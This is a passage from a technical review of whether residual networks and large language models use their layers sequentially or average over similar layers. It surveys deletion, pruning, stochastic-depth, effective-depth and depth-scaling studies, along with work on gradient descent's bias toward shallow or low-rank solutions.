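*Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* reports a stricter test on six 101-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any module except the first had a negligible effect, and the estimate approached its final value smoothly from module to module. But when the researchers applied the last module of each stage up to 16 extra times, without scaling it down, accuracy fell in every stage. The networks seemed to approach the answer step by step and then move past it.

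The researchers saw the same overshoot in small networks they trained on a simple two-number problem, including one with identical weights in every module. Such a network could have represented a procedure that settles on the answer, but training did not find one. This counts against refinement in the strict sense, where the process converges. It fits averaging better, but it also fits a looser kind of refinement, in which modules make corrections over a fixed number of steps and have never learned to stop.

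If the modules in a stage all did the same thing, they could share one set of weights. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016) reported that networks with shared weights performed about as well as ordinary ones. When Jastrzębski and colleagues shared weights among the later modules of each stage in a 110-layer network, it trained badly until they gave each repetition its own normalisation. Its test error was then 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a 38-layer network with about as many weights and 6.13% for the ordinary 110-layer network. Repeating the same step therefore gave a little under half the benefit of the extra modules, and the rest came from giving them different weights.

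### Dropping modules during training

Training can also make a network more tolerant of missing modules. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, skipped a random set of modules for each batch of training images. Early modules compute features that later ones need, so they are more likely to stay. In a network of L modules, the probability of keeping module ℓ is

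p = 1 − ℓ/(2L),

which falls from nearly 1 at the bottom to ½ at the top. About 40 of 54 modules are active on average. At test time all of them run, but the network multiplies each module's output by its p, to match how often later modules received that output during training.

Stochastic depth, which randomly skips residual blocks during training, lowered the test error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25% and cut training time by about a quarter. In a 1,202-layer network, it lowered the error from 6.67% to 4.91%, so the extra depth became useful instead of harmful. It did not improve a 152-layer network on ImageNet.

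Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for the gains in accuracy. Shorter networks pass stronger gradients to the early layers, and training many overlapping networks of different depths produces an implicit ensemble. Greff and colleagues suggested a third reason, that random skipping discourages modules from relying on one another, so refinement works with any number of steps. The gains are compatible with all three explanations.

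Veit and colleagues also deleted single modules from a network trained with stochastic depth. It was only slightly more resilient than the ordinary network, mainly at the downsampling modules, and they concluded that ordinary residual networks already do not depend on individual modules. But deleting one module had damaged the ordinary network so little that stochastic depth could hardly have improved on it. Korol and colleagues skipped many modules at once, and found that stochastic depth made a 110-layer network much more resilient on average.

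Stochastic depth also changes what the layers compute. Jacobs and colleagues found that dropping layers more often in small vision transformers made the remaining layers' outputs more alike and the networks easier to imitate with a few repeated layers. In *Residual Alignment*, stochastic depth strengthened the alignment between modules. The similarity between layers in such a network is therefore partly a result of the training method, and is weaker evidence of what gradient descent would find without stochastic depth.

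### Spare on average, but not for every image

A module that seems unnecessary on average may be essential for a few images. Suppose each of 54 modules is needed for a different 0.5% of images. Deleting any one module would raise the error by at most half a percentage point, which is barely noticeable compared with the jump to 90% error when a plain network loses a layer. But 27% of images would still need one of the modules.

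Networks can learn to use different layers for different images. In the CIFAR-100 highway network of Srivastava and colleagues, most gates were active on average, but only a few were active for any one image, and which ones were active varied between images. Veit and Belongie (2017), in *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs*, later built residual networks that choose which layers to run for each image, and these learned to use different layers for different categories. The 50-layer and 101-layer versions outperformed ordinary residual networks while using 20% and 33% less computation, respectively. Both designs include a mechanism for choosing layers, so they show that specialisation can be useful, but not that ordinary residual networks specialise to the same degree.

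A change that hardly affects average accuracy may still affect difficult images. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that removing individual weights from a network mostly affected examples that were also harder for people to classify. Deleting layers may have a similar effect, but the 2016 results include only average error, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

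Other modules may also compensate for a missing one. *Explicitising The Implicit Intrepretability of Deep Neural Networks Via Duality* (2022) makes this argument for the ensemble view, in which good members compensate for corrupted ones. If two modules detect the same feature and either is enough, the feature is lost only when both are deleted, so single deletions would wrongly suggest that neither matters. In a refining network, a later module can also compensate by making a larger correction, as in the example with ten modules. A module may therefore contribute to the intact network even if the network still performs well after it is deleted.

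Severe damage can be misleading too, because later parts of the network may be unable to use an unfamiliar input. Viespoli and Nanni found that ViT-Base tolerated moderate pruning much better if they trained a new linear classifier on top and left all its other weights unchanged. They used different image tasks, so the comparison with ImageNet is loose, but much of the useful information had evidently survived. Deletion measures how well the rest of a network performs without a module. Many language models also perform well after deletion, but we need other measurements to tell whether their later layers build on the results of earlier ones.

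## Do large language models use their depth, or average over similar layers?

Large language models seem to both use their depth and average over similar layers. In the most closely studied models, layers in the first half build features that later layers use, while most layers in the second half adjust the next-token prediction without depending much on one another. Loss also falls with depth at about the rate expected from averaging. But removing a single layer can badly damage a model's arithmetic, so the layers do not all have the same function.

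The layers counted below are whole transformer layers, not single modules.

### Removing and swapping layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated Veit and colleagues' deletion test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other hardly changed the model's perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but changing the first layer was again catastrophic. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, and models with more layers were more robust.

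Another test is to overwrite one layer's weights with a copy of another's. If two layers make similar noisy contributions to the same answer, swapping them or overwriting one with the other should do little harm. If they do different jobs that do not depend on each other, swapping them is still harmless, but overwriting a layer means its job no longer gets done.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, swapped neighbouring layers and, in a separate test, overwrote one with a copy of the other. The paper measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, the divergence after overwriting was below 0.1 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged 1.13 when the worse of the two layers replaced the other, and 0.37 when the better one did. Swapping never did more harm than overwriting in any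 model. Neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Medium therefore behave almost like copies, while many of those in Qwen3-8B seem to do different things. The Qwen3-8B result is not conclusive, because overwriting also runs the copied layer twice, which can do damage by itself.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, gave each layer a Block Influence score, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output, and removed many of the lowest-scoring layers at once. Removing 10 of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from 55.0% to either 52.2% or 54.7% (the paper gives both figures). Late layers generally matter little, but removing the last layer from the 7B model raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Almost all of the increase came from losing that layer's feed-forward module, which Men and colleagues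 think works as part of the final classifier.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of consecutive layers that rotated the running sum by the smallest angle, then briefly retrained the model to compensate. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat until they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B or about 20% in Qwen models, then dropped suddenly to chance. The retrained models' next-token loss rose slowly with every layer removed, without a sudden jump. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test can therefore stay the same while the model's next-token predictions get worse.

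### Removal hurts reasoning more than recall

Gromov and colleagues also found that Llama 2 70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as soon as they removed any layers. They suggested that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones help with reasoning. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this, but shows that the answer depends on the model and the scoring method.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers mattered. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also lowered scores sharply. The questions were the same, so comparing probabilities had missed much of the damage.

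This seems to conflict with Gromov and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 70B kept its MMLU accuracy after heavy pruning, even when it wrote out its reasoning first. But they used a much larger model and retrained it after pruning, whereas Song and colleagues removed layers without retraining. Some of the damage in the smaller models may therefore have come from the remaining layers receiving unfamiliar inputs, as in the pruned vision transformers.

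Song and colleagues found that only the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B were critical for looking up a stored value. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B depended heavily on particular layers, including layers 6, 23 and 35, and the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. But layer 35 is the last layer, so removing it may impair the model's ability to turn the running sum of layer outputs into words, rather than its ability to reason.

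Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether retraining can restore what pruning removes. They took out a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the rest on answers written by the original model. The pruned model recovered about 90% of the original's performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks such as maths and programming. Training all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems helped more, but still left a large gap:

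| Model | Original accuracy on GSM8K | After pruning | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

These models had limited retraining, so the gap does not prove that a shallower model could never do as well. Shrestha and colleagues also examined a version of Llama 3.1 that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further training on the original model's answers, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, but it differed from their own pruned models in too many ways for a close comparison.

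They then removed one layer at a time. To rule out that the models had only become bad at writing long answers, they asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama sharply reduced accuracy. Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused many errors in matching parentheses in code. Removing a layer affected article summarisation much less.

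Some middle layers are essential for particular skills, which counts against the idea that they are all interchangeable members of an ensemble. This is weaker evidence that layers work in sequence, because removing the only layer that does a certain sum would ruin arithmetic even if that layer didn't use the results of any earlier sum.

According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that the layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially depending on the objective used to identify them.

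### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested dependence between layers more directly. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on maths problems from GSM8K, then ran it again with one layer skipped. If a later layer normally adds u to the running sum and adds u′ after the skip, the effect on that layer is

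‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖.

An effect of 0 means the later layer did exactly what it would have done anyway. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all prompts and tokens, so that the test would detect a deep computation even if the model rarely used it.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but changed the final prediction about as much. So the late layers matter, but work mostly independently of one another. Averaging over similar layers would produce this result, but so would layers that perform different computations in parallel.

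They also skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Apart from a few at the very top, layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens. Some decline is unavoidable, because what layer 60 writes for one token can reach later tokens only through the attention modules in layers 61 to 80. But that limit tightens gradually with depth, so it does not explain the sharp drop around the middle.

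Two other measurements changed at about the same depth. In much of the first half, layers tended to add outputs that pointed against the running sum, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the second half, layers tended to reinforce the sum. The model's prediction also starts to resemble its final one in the second half, as measured by the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the running sum partway through. Late layers appear to mainly refine the probabilities of the next token.

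If extra layers allow new kinds of computation, a deep model should contain intermediate results that are hard to predict from a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one. They concluded that the large model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. This plausibly describes the overall pattern, but a linear map can predict most of a vector and still miss a small part that matters a lot for hard problems.

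### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that solved problems by composition should need more layers for problems with more steps, because each step depends on the previous step's result. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later layers and later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a model had to chain together to answer a question. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B a single two-step factual question and found no sign that the second half of the network contributed to the second step, although the pattern was less clear than for arithmetic.

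These are averages over 20 examples at each level. They are also informative only if the model solves the harder problems within one pass through its layers. If it guesses, or if the text already spells out the intermediate steps, the harder problems don't require deeper computation at any single token.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these tests to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and defined effective depth in three ways. The cosine measure is the layer where modules switch, on average, from opposing the running sum to reinforcing it. The two logit-lens measures are the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%. The table gives each measure as a share of the total number of layers,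 for the instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K.

| Parameters | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By the cosine measure, the share stayed roughly constant as models grew. It also changed little with task difficulty. For the largest model in the table, it was 0.69 on everyday common-sense questions, 0.73 on GSM8K and 0.69 on competition maths. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth than the models they came from. Hu and colleagues infer that the trained models reason better because they write more. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next pass through all the layers, so it can carry out a long sequence of steps in text even if each pass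 is shallow.

Hu and colleagues conclude that language models fail to use their full depth. Their logit-lens figures do not obviously support this, since a model whose prediction forms only after 92% of its layers could well be using nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures are unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the KL measure gave 0.75 on common-sense questions, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on competition maths.

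Transformers can learn to use more layers for later steps of a problem. Csordás and colleagues trained models of 244 million parameters from scratch on generated maths problems, and all of the models did this in the examples they examined. The effect was strongest in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and when the model was trained to predict only the answer, not the question. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly did not produce the effect. The flat depth scores of pretrained models therefore do not reflect a limit of the architecture. They may partly result from training on ordinary text, much of which is unpredictable no matter how much computation a model does.

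### Loss that falls in inverse proportion to depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues make the most detailed case for averaging in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). They compare ensemble averaging with two alternatives. In compositional use, each layer computes something more abstract from the results of earlier layers. In smooth refinement, which they call "procedural assembly", each layer takes a small step along a smooth path from input to output.

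Liu and colleagues first measured the angle through which each layer turns the running sum in Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers. The first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between made smaller turns of similar size. For the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, the running sum stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turned the running sum less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They argue that if the layers worked by composition, easy tokens would finish early and deeper models would add new stages at the end.

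They then separated the effect of depth on loss from the effects of width and training data, using a formula with one term for each:

loss = L₀ + a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ.

Here m is the model's width, ℓ its number of layers, D the amount of training data and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The formula, fitted to about 200 training runs of the Chinchilla language models, matched the measured losses to within 0.4% on average. The exponent for depth, β, was 1.2 ± 0.3. If β is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to limited depth and leaves the rest unchanged.

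Averaging explains an exponent of 1. Suppose each of ℓ layers supplies 1/ℓ of the answer and makes an error of size ε/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and by the central limit theorem their sum has a typical size of √ℓ × ε/ℓ = ε/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so these errors add a loss proportional to ε²/ℓ. Going from 10 layers to 40 would halve the error and cut this part of the loss to a quarter. If all the layers made the same error, adding layers would not reduce the total error.

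In smooth refinement, the error comes from replacing a curve with ℓ straight steps. Each step has an error of about 1/ℓ², and ℓ independent errors of this size add up to about 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss then falls as 1/ℓ³, much faster than in the language models. But this assumes that training has made each step nearly as good as it could be. If imperfect training leaves an error of about 1/ℓ in each step, the loss falls only as 1/ℓ.

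| Use of layers | Error per layer | Total error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1/ℓ | 1/√ℓ | 1/ℓ |
| Smooth refinement, well trained | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ^1.5 | 1/ℓ³ |
| Smooth refinement, poorly trained | 1/ℓ | 1/√ℓ | 1/ℓ |

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions by training small student networks of 6 to 48 residual modules to imitate a fixed teacher with 128. When every module of the teacher had the same weights, its running sum followed a smooth path, and the students' exponent was about 1 early in training and approached 3 later. When the teacher's modules had independent random weights, its path was jagged, like a random walk. The students could not follow it step by step, and their exponent stayed close to 1. Their updates were also small and even, with little correlation between neighbours, as in the language models. Liu and colleagues therefore concluded that averaging is the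 most likely explanation for the language models.

As the last row of the table shows, students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked, meaning that one output was far more likely than the rest. These students learned so slowly that they had not finished when the experiment ended. Next-token predictions are often sharply peaked too, so smooth refinement with imperfect training remains a serious alternative. Liu and colleagues set it aside because they wanted to explain the loss after training has converged, but it is not clear that the Chinchilla models had converged.

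The weak correlation between updates is consistent with averaging but doesn't prove it. Suppose each update contains a shared signal of size 1 and an unrelated error of size 3. The cosine similarity between two updates is then only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, yet averaging 48 of them keeps the whole signal and shrinks the error to 0.43. But layers that do unrelated jobs would also produce weakly correlated updates.

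If the exponents for width and depth are both 1, the best way to enlarge a model is to increase the two in proportion. The number of parameters N grows roughly as width squared times depth, so the width and depth terms then both fall as N^(−1/3). This prediction is very close to the exponent of 0.34 that the original Chinchilla analysis found, but the match adds little support because Liu and colleagues fitted their formula to the same family of models.

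### Groups of layers with different jobs

Updates of similar size do not rule out composition, because a layer that combines two earlier results might turn the running sum as far as one that repeats its neighbour's work. Liu and colleagues accept a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions. Layers would average within each group, and later groups would use what earlier ones produced. A deeper model would have larger groups but not more of them, so loss would still fall as 1/ℓ.

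Liu and colleagues illustrate this with factual recall in Pythia-12b. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should predict "Seattle". They corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made the model fail, then restored the correct running sum at one layer and one token at a time to see where this recovered the answer. This picked out an earlier group of layers that combined the words of the name and retrieved information about the Space Needle, and a later group that used "downtown" to extract the city. The second step needs the result of the first, so this is composition, but of only two stages in a network of many layers. The example is also a single prompt about one fact, so it does not show that a model can chain two separate facts within a pass.

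Lad and colleagues had proposed a similar division into four stages. Early layers combine tokens into words and names, the next layers build features, those after the middle turn the features into predictions, and the last few sharpen the predictions. They suspected that ensemble-like voting happens mainly in the third stage. This agrees well with what Csordás and colleagues later found, that layers in the second half depend little on one another.

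Csordás and colleagues also found direct links between particular layers. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread to other layers. Most pairs of layers showed little connection across tokens, but a few showed a strong one, not always between layers close together. Such links are typical of induction heads, which are pairs of attention components that continue a repeated pattern. One component records which token came before each token, and the other uses that record to find what followed the current token last time. A model could have a few important links like these even if its overall behaviour looks like averaging.

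### What a low effective-depth score means

Some measures of effective depth give extremely low values. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define theirs by how similar the running sum is at different layers. Let ρ(k) be the average similarity between layers k apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model with L layers, the effective depth is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

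where k runs from 1 to L − 1. If the running sums at different layers are unrelated, D equals L. If they are all the same, D is 1. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers but a D of only 1.34, which makes it look as if nearly all its layers are wasted.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the running sum carries old contributions forward. Suppose every layer adds something completely new, unrelated to all the other updates and equally large. The sum after layer i still makes up i of the j contributions in the sum after layer j, and the similarity between the two works out as i/j. Adding up i/j over all pairs of layers gives L(L − 1)/4, so the denominator in the formula becomes 1 + (L − 1)/2, and

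D = 2L/(L + 1).

This score is always below 2. A 64-layer model whose layers never repeated one another would score 1.97, so we should compare 1.34 with 1.97, not with 64.

Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues measured scored 21–44% below this reference value. Correlations between the updates, rather than differences in their size, explained the shortfall. A simple calculation using the measured sizes and correlations predicted even lower scores than the models had. The sixteenth model, Gemma 3 12B, scored above the reference because of unusually large values at the first token, and fell below it once the researchers corrected for these.

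Layers that average should make correlated updates, so this result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' account. It does not confirm the account, however, because untrained networks with random weights also had low scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was about 1.1 with random weights and 1.5 after training, so training made its layers more distinct. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower D relative to their number of layers did better on MMLU. The larger models in this group were both deeper and more capable, so this does not mean that redundancy helps, but a low score is clearly not a sign of a weak model.

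Liu and colleagues found weakly correlated updates and Gahtan and colleagues found correlated ones, but these findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues compared the directions of neighbouring updates for the same token. Gahtan and colleagues tested whether two layers respond similarly to the same pairs of texts, using a measure that ignores rotation. Two layers that write the same information in perpendicular directions would count as uncorrelated on the first measure and identical on the second.

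The table compares the main definitions of effective depth.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of removal (Gromov and colleagues) | Layers left when MMLU accuracy collapses | 40–48 of 80, Llama 2 70B |
| Depth score (Csordás and colleagues) | Average layer number, weighted by effect on later layers and tokens | Same for easy and hard problems, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Cosine measure (Hu and colleagues) | Layers before modules start to reinforce the running sum | 47 of 64, Qwen2.5 32B |
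| KL measure (Hu and colleagues) | Layers before the prediction is about halfway to its final form | 59 of 64, Qwen2.5 32B |
| Similarity measure (Gahtan and colleagues) | Distinct states of the running sum | 1.34 of 64, Qwen3.5-27B |

For models with 64 layers, the results range from 1.34 to 59. Only the depth score is based on how much later layers depend on earlier ones, and even that does not distinguish one long chain of steps from many short ones. None of these numbers measures how many sequential steps a model needs to produce its answer.

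## Does gradient descent prefer solutions that need few layers?

Gradient descent often learns computations that need only a few steps first, and sometimes goes on to learn deeper ones. In one experiment, a transformer first memorised the answers to two-step questions. After about fifty times as much training, it had replaced this memorisation with a two-step calculation. Deep networks also have biases that resemble a preference for few layers, but short gradient paths do not explain them.

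### The selection argument

The short gradient paths that Veit and colleagues measured suggest how such a preference could arise:

1. Most of the gradient comes through short paths.
2. Training therefore first learns what short paths can compute.
3. Once this fits the training data, the error is small and so is the gradient.
4. The network never learns deeper solutions that would have fitted equally well.

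A network with four weights shows how gradient descent could favour a short path. Its output is a + b₁b₂b₃, and its target is 1. The weight a forms a one-layer path to the output, and the b weights form a three-layer path. The gradient for b₁ is the gradient for a multiplied by b₂b₃, so if every weight starts at 0.1, the gradient for b₁ is initially a hundredth of the gradient for a. When gradient descent on the squared error, in small steps, reaches the target, a supplies 99.9% of the output. The b weights then stop changing because the error is zero.

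Changing the starting weights or the optimiser gives a different result:

| Starting weights | Update rule | Output from a | Output from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 | Gradient descent | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| a at 0.1, chain weights at 0.8 | Gradient descent | 25% | 75% |
| All 0.1 | Every weight moves at the same speed | 68% | 32% |

The last row is a rough model of Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with a small gradient can move about as fast as one with a large gradient.

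Each step of the argument can fail in real networks. The claim that gradients flow mainly through short paths has reasonable support in small image networks, but the rough estimate for Llama 3.1 8B gave much longer paths relative to depth.

The claim that training first learns solutions that need few layers is most plausible when the modules' outputs start near zero, because the network then computes roughly its input plus a sum of one-module functions. As the outputs grow, the computation can become deeper even if the gradient still comes mainly through short paths.

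*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that most explanations of networks' preference for simple functions appeal to the loss function or to gradient descent. With the usual classification loss, the signal to raise the right answer's score is 1 minus the probability the network gives that answer, so it shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 as the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.999. This leaves little signal to replace whichever solution the network learns first, whether it is shallow or deep. Adam cancels much of the effect, because if every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, its steps soon return to about their old size.

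The weakest part of the argument is its conclusion that deeper solutions never appear. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, continues after the error is nearly zero. It can gradually move the network to a solution with smaller weights, even if that solution is deeper. The effective paths may also lengthen during training, which would give deep solutions more gradient later.

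The argument also does not apply to data that shallow solutions cannot fit. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes tasks that a model cannot solve in one pass unless it has some minimum number of layers. A larger dataset can have a similar effect, because a shortcut that is right 99% of the time leaves 10 errors in 1,000 examples but 10,000 in a million, and those errors keep contributing to the gradient. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that learners move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as data increases, although their theory measures complexity by description length, not depth.

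### Plain networks that separate the classes early

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, report what looks like direct evidence of a preference for few layers. For each layer of a trained image classifier, they averaged the layer's outputs over the training examples of each class. They then assigned every training example to the class with the nearest average. The separability depth is the first layer at which the share of wrong assignments is no more than a chosen limit ε. If no layer meets the limit, the separability depth is the total number of layers. (Galanti and colleagues call this measure the ε-effective depth.)

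Their minimal depth hypothesis is that each dataset has some depth L₀ such that all networks with at least L₀ layers separate the classes from about layer L₀ onwards. On CIFAR-10, they trained convolutional networks of various depths with 400 channels per layer. In every network with eight or more hidden layers, each layer from the eighth onwards separated nearly 100% of the training examples. Networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing images) followed the same pattern.

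A deeper network could instead have spread the computation across its layers and separated the classes only near the top. The language models that Csordás and colleagues compared came closer to this, since their layers matched best at the same relative depth. The image networks seem to have used only about as many layers as the task required, though Galanti and colleagues point out that the layer where they separated the classes need not be the earliest possible one.

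Short residual paths cannot be the cause, because these networks had no skip connections. Gradient descent may be only part of the cause. All the networks were trained with weight decay, and the hypothesis is limited to that case, so we cannot tell how much of the effect would remain without it.

After the classes are separated, the remaining layers can still reduce the risk of errors on new images by tightening each class's cluster and moving the clusters apart. If two classes form wide clusters that almost touch, assigning each example to the nearer centre may work perfectly on the training data, but a new image near the boundary could easily end up on the wrong side. In these networks, the classes did become more tightly clustered with depth, on both training and test images, but the practical benefit was small. For narrower networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, going from 16 to 20 layers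 lowered the test error only from 26.59% to 26.48%.

Galanti and colleagues also gave some training images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. In a 10-layer network trained on MNIST, with ε at 1%, randomising 2% of the labels raised the separability depth from 5 to 10. This suggests that networks use more layers when the data require it, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the threshold. About one random label in ten is still correct, so about 1.8% of the labels were wrong. A layer that recognised every digit perfectly would disagree with all of these wrong labels and exceed the 1% limit. To stay within the limit, a layer has to reflect the memorisation of nearly half of them.

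The network also had only 10 layers, so the measure could not exceed 10. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 2%, randomizing 10% or 25% of the labels raised the separability depth only from 5 to 6.

### Why a preference for low rank is different

Deep networks also tend to produce low-rank features, which vary in only a few independent directions. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured this with effective rank in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*. A matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called singular values. Its effective rank is high if these are all similar and low if a few are much larger than the rest.

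Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random sets of weights for networks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. The deeper networks tended to have features of lower effective rank. The difference remained after gradient descent reduced the training error to zero on a task with many solutions. In this test, networks of 4 or 8 layers did better on new data than shallower or deeper ones, so a stronger preference for low rank did not always help.

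Repeated multiplication partly explains the bias toward low-rank features. If a layer multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.8, ten such layers multiply them by 1 and about 0.11, so the first dominates. The bias also appeared with several other optimisers and even with random search, so gradient descent is not its only source. Huh and colleagues conjecture that in deeper networks, a larger share of possible weight settings produces low-rank features.

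Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, found a further reason in deep linear classifiers trained without weight decay. Low-rank matrices lose less of their size when multiplied together. Suppose five weight matrices each have size 1, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared singular values, and each spreads it equally over the same r directions. Their product then has size 1/r². Placing ten classes equally far apart takes nine directions, which gives a size of 1/81, while placing them around a circle takes two, which gives 1/4. The circle therefore produces scores about 20 times as large from weights of the same size, and larger scores can reduce the training loss further.

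However, the higher-rank, equally spaced arrangement remained a stable solution, and greater width pushed randomly initialised networks towards higher rank. Garrod and colleagues suggest that the low-rank solutions may generalise worse, because they make the network more confident while leaving smaller angles between the classes.

Low rank is a different property from low depth. A single layer can compute a low-rank function, and so can fifty layers in sequence. The clearest example of the difference is the identity function, which a residual network can compute without using any modules, so a preference for few layers would favour it. But the identity preserves every direction, so it has full rank, and a preference for low rank would count against it.

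When Huh and colleagues trained plain ReLU networks to reproduce linear functions, shallow networks fitted them perfectly, but the training loss rose with the depth of the network and the rank of the function. This resembles the degradation problem that led He and colleagues to add skip connections. The low-rank bias may help explain why deep plain networks are hard to train, but it is not evidence that residual networks prefer shallow computations.

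### Do mixed path lengths help after training?

Skip connections make networks easier to train and change which functions a network of a given size can compute. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand, 2025) shows that a plain network can imitate a residual module, using a method that doubles the width. The paper also tests whether having both long and short paths improves accuracy for reasons other than easier training.

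To reduce the influence of training difficulties, they started with a fully trained 23-layer network that had no skip connections around its nonlinear layers. They replaced its ReLUs with units whose slope for negative inputs could change. A slope of 0 gives an ordinary ReLU, while a slope of 1 makes the unit linear. They then trained the network further, with a penalty that pushed the slopes towards 1.

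Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand compared two versions of the network at the same average path length, counted in nonlinear units. In one, each channel had its own slope. If only some channels in a layer became linear, some paths through that layer went through a nonlinear unit while others did not, much as with a skip connection. In the other, all the channels in a layer shared a slope, so removing nonlinearity left a shorter network whose paths were all the same length.

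On ImageNet, the version with mixed path lengths was more accurate once the average length fell below about 12, and its advantage grew as the average fell further. The surviving paths had a spread of lengths similar to that of an ordinary residual network, although the procedure did not require this. On CIFAR-100, the advantage appeared only at lower averages.

When Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand started from a 56-layer residual network, adjusting each channel separately brought little benefit at average path lengths above 4, but it brought much more when they started from the same network without skip connections. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come simply from finer control over which nonlinear units to keep, and it supports their view that restricting the network to a single path length does the harm. They acknowledge that networks trained from scratch might behave differently.

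The experiment does not show that gradient descent favours shallow solutions, because an explicit penalty removed the nonlinear units. But it does weaken the inference that longer paths must be useless if residual networks perform well, since short paths may work well in combination with longer ones.

### When memorising and reasoning both fit the data

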